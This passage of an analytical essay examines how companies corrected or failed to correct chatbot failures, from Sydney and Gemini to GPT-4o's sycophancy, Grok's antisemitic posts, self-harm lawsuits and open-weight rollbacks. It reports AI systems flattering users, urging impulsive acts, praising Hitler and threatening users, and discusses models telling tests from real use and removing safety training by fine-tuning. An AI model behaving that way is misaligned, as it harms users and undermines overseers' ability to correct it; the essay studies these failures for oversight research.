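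Google's efforts to avoid bad images had therefore produced other bad images. Google had also tuned Gemini to avoid the violent or sexual pictures and likenesses of real people that earlier image generators had made. A developer correcting a model's behaviour can overcorrect, and ordinary use will reveal this only if the result looks absurd. A Black Viking looks absurd, but a slightly skewed mixture of faces in pictures of office workers would have drawn much less attention.

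Google removed Gemini's ability to generate images of people rather than restoring an earlier version. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports that Google took the feature back for internal testing and promised extensive tests before its return. Images of people began to come back only in late August 2024, with a newer image model, so Google stopped the failure within days but took about six months to repair it. Raghavan would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results, only that Google would act whenever it identified a problem. This commits Google to correcting failures after release, not to preventing them.

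### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it was more inclined to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the chatbot endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It is the most detailed account that any of the four companies published of its own failure.

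The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores each answer on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

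OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in them can reverse the result. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
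| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model and none of the signals is bad in itself.

This is the clearest case of misalignment among the four failures. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The training signals rewarded it anyway, and the model became sycophantic even though it was able to answer frankly.

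OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but none of its evaluations tracked sycophancy. The automated ones covered skills such as mathematics and coding, safety in high-stakes conversations and general personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with everyone else's. The test therefore judged the new model partly by the same approval that OpenAI had just trained it to get. Microsoft had the same problem in 2023, when its post on the week of Sydney's threats reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's answers were thumbs-up.

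The remaining check was OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking with each new version before it launches. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the numbers over their impressions and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which immediately reduced much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed from the first installation to the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the failure,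 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

That first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May and came with promises about future launches:

- The company would treat faults of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to the impressions of its expert testers.
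- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before general release.
- It would announce even small updates, together with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The rollback undid the update, and OpenAI explained its failure more fully than the other three companies explained theirs. But the rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's sycophancy continued. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April.

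### Grok

Grok failed publicly three times in 2025 by the end of summer, and each time xAI blamed the instructions that shape its answers. In February, users found a line in the system prompt of its newest model telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

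The July failure was far worse. Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation. An update to code outside the model had brought obsolete instructions back into use at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI's staff noticed the replies the next morning, then ran experiments to find the lines responsible, including ablations (removing parts to see whether the behaviour stops). The lines included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging.

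According to xAI, these lines made Grok repeat and reinforce whatever extremist views were already in the discussion. Musk had similarly called the chatbot "too compliant to user prompts" on 9 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, which puts the shutdown at about 3 pm on 8 July, at least three hours after the staff had seen the problem. The company then removed the code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

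Critics had reason to doubt that xAI's explanation, an update that made Grok echo users' posts, was complete. On 6 July, the day before that update, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. xAI deleted the line on 8 July, during the uproar. Journalists had also already reported replies from Grok on 6 July about Jewish executives and their influence in Hollywood. Echoing did not explain every case either. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one of the most widely shared examples Grok had started the antisemitism itself, in a discussion with no earlier bigoted posts. Engadget also reported Nazi references, some of them unprompted.

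The two explanations differ less than they seem to, because both involve a line that xAI wrote and that encouraged Grok to offend. xAI describes only the return of the old instructions as an accident, not their content. The line in the public prompt was probably not enough by itself, since the worst replies came only after the later update, but the replies of 6 July suggest that the drift had begun before that update.

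Grok went far beyond its instructions, whichever of them mattered most. The published lines gave it permission to offend, but none told it to admire Hitler, and it praised him anyway. By xAI's account, the instructions led Grok to ignore its "core values". This part of the episode resembles misalignment, though in the rest Grok was more like an employee following bad orders.

### The four corrections compared

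| Case | Time from release to the company's fix | Earlier sign | Company's explanation | Company's action | Was the cause gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | 10 days | User's complaint in November 2022 | Long conversations confused the model | Capped conversations, then raised the cap | Doubtful at first; later changes may have helped |
| Gemini images, 2024 | About 3 weeks | None known | Tuning for variety and caution went too far | Switched off images of people | Not until a new version, about 6 months later |
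| GPT-4o, 2025 | 3 days to the prompt change, 5 to the end of the rollback | Expert testers' unease | New training signals weakened the main one | Restored the earlier version | The new signals were gone; some sycophancy remained |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Failures in February and May | Obsolete instructions came back into use | Disabled replies, then removed the code | The blamed lines were gone; critics doubted the explanation |

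None of the four systems could have resisted correction. Sydney came closest, but only in words. It told Gupta that nobody would listen, which a person might say to prevent a complaint, but Gupta complained anyway. Lazar's recording shows the threats against him disappearing, which could look like concealment. A content filter is a more likely explanation, since Microsoft described software that checks generated replies and can withhold those it flags.

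Using the invented probabilities given earlier for weak systems, someone who thought lasting control was 50% likely would raise that to 53% after these four corrections, or to only 51% if the four together count as one independent case.

The failures were also easy to see. Users exposed Sydney, Gemini's images and Grok's February prompt. xAI's staff noticed Grok's July replies themselves, but those were public posts. OpenAI had its own monitoring, but it also counted user feedback among the signals that showed the problem. The GPT-4o update came closest to a hidden fault, because the people in the A/B test liked it and every measurement looked good. A shift towards flattery half as strong would have passed the same tests, and this was one of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year.

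The early signs are more informative than the speed of the repairs, because the reassuring reading depends on people responding to signs as well as to scandals. Gupta's complaint reached Microsoft's support staff and apparently went no further. OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft that the model was not ready, and Microsoft released it anyway. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong, and the company overruled them. xAI had already had two failures when the July update went live. In three of the four cases, somebody had noticed a related problem before the famous failure, and the company acted decisively only after public embarrassment.

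The public record omits cases where a company held a version back because a tester was uneasy, so it favours the pessimistic view. OpenAI withdrew a model that its users' ratings had favoured, which is some evidence that a company will act against its own measurements, and Google left a prominent feature switched off for half a year. But in both cases, leaving the fault in place had become more embarrassing than removing it. Microsoft quickly loosened its cap on conversation length after users asked for longer conversations, which better indicates what a company does when it is under pressure to relax a fix.

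OpenAI and xAI did best at removing the causes of their failures. OpenAI named the training change it thought responsible, and xAI identified particular lines by experiment. Experiments are stronger evidence than a plausible story, if xAI reported them fully. Both explanations come from the companies themselves, and neither company published tests of the repaired system in situations unlike those that caused the scandal. A system that no longer praises Hitler when asked about him might still be too willing to adopt the tone of other kinds of extremist.

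Whether the fixes lasted as the models improved is hardest to judge, because the companies replaced the models within months. Microsoft had already withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, from Twitter soon after its release in 2016 because it posted racist and sexist messages. Scott said in February 2023 that the company had needed to solve those problems to avoid similar mistakes, and Mollman doubted that it had solved them all. At xAI, the February repair lasted less than three months and the May repair less than two. Both times the trouble returned through the instructions and did not require a more capable model.

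## Chatbot harms that continued after they were known

Some chatbot failures continued for months or years after they became public. They should have been easy to correct, because the companies ran the systems on their own servers, the systems could not resist, and journalists, courts and researchers were watching. Only some of the failures count as misalignment. Flattery does, but inventing a court citation is mainly a failure of ability, and Grok edited photographs to undress women because users told it to. All of them are still evidence about whether people stop unwanted behaviour once they know about it.

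### Flattery after the rollback

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had made the model's flattery worse. The tendency was older, and other companies' models had it too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that Perez and colleagues had already found that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user seems to prefer. Sharma and colleagues then studied five assistants, looking for answers that matched the user's views, yielded to the user on facts or copied the user's mistakes.

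In October 2025, six months after the rollback, Stanford researcher Myra Cheng and her colleagues published a broader test of eleven models. When asked about personal conflicts, the models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

OpenAI reported the clearest before-and-after figures when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On prompts designed to invite flattery, the share of sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the company had added a training signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 500 million to more than 700 million between April and August. If ordinary conversations improved as much as the test prompts did, and people used ChatGPT as much as before, the total number of flattering answers fell by about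 40% despite the growth. The correction was real but partial, and OpenAI measured it on its own test.

Outside researchers have since tested many more models, but they measure different things. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* covers 106 models and examines questions that invite agreement, like the one in its title. *SPINE* (2026) measures how models behave when a user keeps pressing them over many turns. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 forum posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers put each post to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash twice, once through the ordinary app and once through the API, the connection that software developers use. They recorded whether each answer validated the poster, avoided direct criticism or accepted the poster's framing of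 the dispute. A company can instruct or configure its app differently from its API, so a low score on one does not guarantee a low score on the other.

The only way to see whether a correction lasts is to give successive models the same test. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) does this with generations of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's comparison covers only two of its own models.

### Self-harm and delusions

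The evidence that chatbots contribute to suicide and delusions comes from families' allegations in lawsuits, companies' counts of users who show signs of distress, and court rulings. So far the rulings have concerned procedure and whether a claim can go forward, and none of those described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). She alleged that the app's design manipulated him with characters that posed as real people, and that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using it.

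On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing the case, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

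The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar suits, so no court will decide what caused Setzer's death unless the settlement falls through. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Character.AI had announced in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules in May 2024 by replacing outright refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. By their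 count, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April.

OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he had misused the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and accused the family of quoting his chats selectively. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the full logs are sealed. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

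Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but the April update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before it. The rollback only restored an earlier version of the model his parents blame. If ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI claims, the main problem was that nothing ended the conversation or brought in another person, not that the danger went unnoticed. According to Metz, a Bloomberg reporter, OpenAI announced parental controls after the suit, along with alerts for when ChatGPT determines that a teenager may be in distress.

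Other cases are still in their early stages. On 3 February 2026 a judge joined the Raine case with eleven others and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The Raines had opposed the move. In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The decision depended on whether the related state cases made the federal one unnecessary. At an emergency hearing the same month, a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man whose former girlfriend alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

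The families and OpenAI partly agree about one possible cause, chatbot memory. Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", and the Raines also blame GPT-4o's memory. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory of past chats sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

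OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed figures any chatbot company has published on this subject. The company estimated how many users showed signs of distress and measured how often its models' replies fell short of its guidelines. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work.

| Sign of distress | Users showing it in a week | Fall in bad replies in ordinary use | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Good replies on hard test cases, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
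|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers cite a figure of 700 million weekly users for August 2025. Of that many users, 0.07% is about 490,000 people and 0.15% is about a million. These numbers don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people in distress would use it even if it were harmless. It may also have helped some of them.

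The counts are uncertain because the conversations are rare. Suppose 10 users in 10,000 are in danger, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will flag about 19 people, only 9 of whom are in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially.

The improvements are probably real, but the last column exaggerates them. In an addendum to its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI says it built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models were handling badly, which makes those models look worse than they are. The clinicians' comparison is more reassuring because people rather than the company's software judged the answers, though any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In that comparison, the new model still gave about half to three fifths as many bad replies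 as GPT-4o.

No independent group has repeated these measurements on ordinary conversations, which only OpenAI can see. The measurements also don't show whether fewer people came to harm. Lawsuits don't show that either, but they do show that the allegations continued. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a boy who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI published its figures. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them. Their suit was one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing the families, announced on 16 October.

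### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had already tried to drop GPT-4o before it published these figures. It removed the model from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The Raines sued later that month.

For the next five months, subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, the model the family blamed. To reduce the risk, OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to safer models partway through. In October, a comparison by OpenAI's own clinicians showed that GPT-4o gave worse answers to people in crisis. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

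OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o in August for safety reasons, so bringing it back did not simply reverse a safety fix. But its return shows that users can get a model restored even when the model does nothing to prevent its own removal, an obstacle the reassuring reading overlooks. Users wanted GPT-4o back partly because of its hold on their emotions, the same quality that worried clinicians.

### Grok's images of real people

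In the summer of 2025 xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, 2026, Euronews). Around the end of the year, users of X began telling Grok to undress people in photographs. By 3 January 2026 they were doing this on a mass scale to pictures of women and children, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). A post from Grok's account that week admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. At the peak, users made thousands of these requests an hour, according to industry watchdogs cited in *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

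The first restriction, in place by 9 January, let only paying subscribers make or edit images through Grok on X, though anyone could still generate them for free in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January X announced new measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Mahima Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

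Desmarais reports that a think tank examined what users made with Grok in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sex. This is weak evidence about whether the restrictions worked, because xAI meant to allow adult images of invented people, and the sample comes from about the time the restrictions took effect.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters sent Grok prompts after the January announcement, and it still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the flood of such images from Grok's public account had stopped. The reporters designed their prompts to find failures, so the test does not measure how often ordinary users still got such images. But it does show that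 a month after the scandal, the correction had worked best where the public could see the output.

### Invented citations in court

On 22 June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. By May 2025, when he wrote this, there were 116 similar court cases in twelve countries, 20 of them from that month.

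His count came from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, usually a false citation. Later counts come from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and from the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
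|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 (Willison) | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law) | 712 | 2.7 |
| 8 May 2026 (Charlotin) | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 (Vaquill) | 2,184 | 5.1 |

The total grew about twelvefold in a year, but the pace stopped rising in 2026. This might be because lawyers have become more careful, models now make up fewer cases, or judges have grown tired of writing about the problem. The dates are also rough, because Charlotin sometimes adds older decisions. Law360 Canada (2026) separately counted Canadian tribunal decisions that flagged invented cases and found 7 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a rate of about 125 a year.

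UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds that people without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases and lawyers for the other 40%, and that the count includes only people who got caught. Remedies so far have included fines, court rules and training courses. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, observed that the problem persisted despite these remedies and despite evidence that specialised legal research tools also make things up. One study cited by the UNC librarians found that such tools did so 17% to 33% of the time.

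One narrow correction did work. The judge in *Mata* attached an invented opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, and the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported its text as if it were real. They removed it within days, and only one other court has cited the invented case since, to warn against citing invented cases. The databases' operators could remove this specific error because they controlled the whole system, whereas nobody controls what every litigant types into a chatbot.

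### Why known harms persist

These harms continued partly because developers did not know their cause, but that explains less than critics claim. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, which was still a problem in August 2025, as a failure that nobody can properly analyse, because developers grow AI models through training and do not design their parts. OpenAI did name the training signals it thought responsible for the April update. But it could not find and remove whatever makes models flatter people in general, so it trained against the behaviour and measured the result.

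Grok's images had a clear cause, since xAI had built a tool that made adult pictures and edited photographs. xAI could have switched off the editing of people, as Google had switched off Gemini's images of people in 2024, but it chose to charge for the feature first. OpenAI also followed what customers wanted when it returned GPT-4o to subscribers. Thubron reports that OpenAI relaxed some of its restrictions on mental-health conversations a month after introducing them. A company may have good reasons to do this, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss sadness fails people who need to talk, but it also has commercial reasons.

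The Raines also allege that OpenAI deliberately put engagement ahead of safety, a claim no court has tested. The evidence that flattery is commercially useful is stronger. Cheng and her colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. A company that removes flattery can therefore expect some customers to be less satisfied.

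Some harms also continue because no single case forces anyone to act. A death after months of private conversation has many possible causes, and Garcia's case was settled about fifteen months after her complaint without a finding on the cause. Responsibility for invented citations is spread even more widely. Charlotin's entries name ChatGPT, Claude and research tools from established legal publishers, and each user is supposed to check the result, so there is no single product to withdraw.

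Growth in use can also hide an improvement. If the share of AI-assisted court filings with invented citations fell by 80% while the number of AI-assisted filings grew tenfold, the number with invented citations would still double. An observer would conclude that correction had failed or worked depending on whether they saw only the count or only the rate. Nobody knows the real figures, because courts do not record which filings involved AI.

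### How much the persistent harms count against the reassuring reading

These cases weaken the argument that people fix AI misbehaviour once they notice it. The systems were weak, their makers could change them at any time, and newspapers had reported the failures. Yet OpenAI had research on emotional reliance in May 2025 and did not add the subject to its standard launch tests until the end of October. If a known fault can last that long when the only obstacles are money and convenience, prompt action against a system that also conceals its behaviour seems less certain.

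One could reply that most of these harms were reduced, and that companies would treat power-seeking differently. OpenAI's customers wanted GPT-4o back, but few customers would pay for a model that steals computing power from its maker. The company would be among the victims, and a theft is easier to trace than a slow decline in someone's mental health. This argument is good when the power-seeking is open and unprofitable. It is weaker for an agent that does valuable work and occasionally exceeds its permissions, because a company might tolerate that for the same reasons it tolerated flattery.

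The odds calculation used earlier for the corrections also applies to these cases. With the invented numbers given there, a complete failure to correct a weak system multiplied the odds of lasting control by 0.4. Slow and partial corrections deserve less weight, because they would be fairly common even if people went on controlling stronger systems. Suppose, again for illustration, that their probability is 30% if control will last and 40% if it will break down at some level of capability. The factor is then 0.75, which would lower a 50% confidence in lasting control to about 43%. That more than cancels the effect of the four quick repairs of Sydney, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, which raised the same 50% to 53% at most.

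If bad replies to suicidal users fell by 65%, that matters a great deal to those users even though about a third remain, because each bad reply avoided is a benefit in itself. A lower rate is less reassuring about the scaling premise, because under that premise a single uncorrected failure could be irreversible.

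## What makes a rollback possible, and where it cannot reach

A rollback replaces a deployed model, prompt or piece of software with its earlier version, and it works only where someone controls every running copy. OpenAI could end the flattering GPT-4o update within days because it ran every copy of the model itself. Microsoft, Google and xAI likewise ran every copy of Sydney, Gemini and Grok.

### How a company serves and replaces a model

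A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A company that hosts a model keeps this file on machines it controls. Whether people use an app such as ChatGPT or connect their own software, their questions go to those machines and only the answers come back.

1. The company's software receives the question and picks the version of the model that will answer it.
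2. It adds the system prompt and the earlier part of the conversation.
3. Chips that already hold the weights in memory compute an answer.
4. Filters, which are separate programs, check the question, the answer or both, and can block a reply.
5. The user receives whatever is left.

To release a new version of a model, engineers load its weights onto some of the machines and send those machines a small share of user requests. If nothing looks wrong, they raise the share until the new version handles every request. They keep the old weights, so they can roll back by running the same process in reverse. This takes time because the files are large and a machine cannot answer requests while it loads them. A company that moved 4% of its traffic every hour would need 25 hours. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

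Engineers can change prompts and filters much faster. Software adds the system prompt to each conversation as text, so one edit reaches every user almost at once, and a filter can be adjusted without touching the weights. OpenAI therefore changed GPT-4o's prompt before it began replacing the model. But the model itself stays the same, so the fault can come back in any conversation the new prompt or filter does not cover.

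In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list the other tools a host has. It can ban users, cap the number of questions, end conversations after a set number of turns (as Microsoft did with Bing), forbid risky uses or stop the model from using other software. It can also take the model off the market or destroy it. Their framework covers only models whose developers control access, and they warn that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for models anyone can download.

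### Four conditions for a rollback

A rollback can solve a problem only if four conditions hold. One organisation must run every copy of the system and have an earlier version it knows to be good. Somebody must notice the fault, and the organisation must be willing to act.

These conditions depend less on how capable a model is than on who holds it and how people use it. Nobody can recall even a weak model once thousands of people have downloaded it, but a company can replace a much stronger one overnight if it runs only on the company's own machines and people can see what is wrong with it. Both readings of the record omit the companies' control over the chatbots, which mattered at least as much to the repairs as people's alertness (the explanation in the reassuring reading) or the systems' weakness (the explanation in the weak-systems reading).

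Developers will probably become less willing to withdraw a model as more people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. If hospitals or power companies had built a model into their work, shutting it down could cause serious harm, and the developer could lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies reserve the right to restrict a model in their contracts, prepare substitutes, and keep a list of critical customers who would retain access when everyone else lost it.

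A rollback also requires someone to notice the fault, which testing before release does not guarantee. Some harms take months to develop, and others arise only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety, adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

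Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. GPT-4o already flattered users before the April 2025 update, so the rollback could not remove the flattery. A model can also become dangerous without changing. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of questions users may send per hour. People then use its model to build agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools over many steps, and someone uses the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company had sold the same model safely for a long time, so it has no better version to restore. Instead, it restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers.

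### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to lose the single operator. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see the questions, filter them or send them to a different version.

Meta lost control of the weights of its first Llama model by accident. In February 2023 it shared them with researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks programmers were running versions of the model on ordinary laptops.

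Withdrawing an openly released model has not worked much better. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of pictures, included links to images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used part of the collection to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image generator. The group behind LAION-5B took it offline, but this did not change the generator, which does not consult its training pictures after training. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, but other people had already uploaded copies, which stayed in use.

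Neither case involved misalignment, but a misaligned model's files would be just as easy to copy. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can roll back every copy of publicly downloadable weights. They add that a model's host can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot be sure that anyone will install a fix.

Government advisers have mostly accepted this point without recommending a ban. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading irreversibly across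 borders and managing them as a shared international interest. It recommends testing the effects of deliberate retraining for harm before a model is released, and developing tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

The most detailed treatment is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the consultancy Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. It points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. The framework offers no way to withdraw a released model that later proves unacceptably dangerous, and leaves the response to the rest of society.

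The developer's safety training may not last after release either, because fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for under $200. Tse and colleagues report that people can also weaken a model's safeguards by mistake when they fine-tune it on harmless, commonly used data.

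Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is a fair description of the evidence. We can infer little from that evidence about a future model with hidden faults. Tse and colleagues also warn that flaws in an open model, including the ability to game monitoring, can spread to the products that people build on it. The developer of a closed model could at least try to replace a flawed model everywhere.

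### How long a dangerous ability stays in one company's hands

Hosted models are still the strongest, so developers can still withdraw the newest abilities, but only until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many tests of ability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

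Other estimates are somewhat longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the general lag at four to eight months, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the true lag is almost twice what public tests show, so a measured lag of four months would be nearly eight.

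Suppose a company finds a dangerous ability in its newest model in January and withdraws the model the same day. If open-weight models lag by four months, one with a similar ability will appear around May, or around September if the lag is eight months. The withdrawal gives people time to prepare but does not keep the ability out of circulation. If the company had taken six months to notice the ability, an open-weight equivalent might already have existed.

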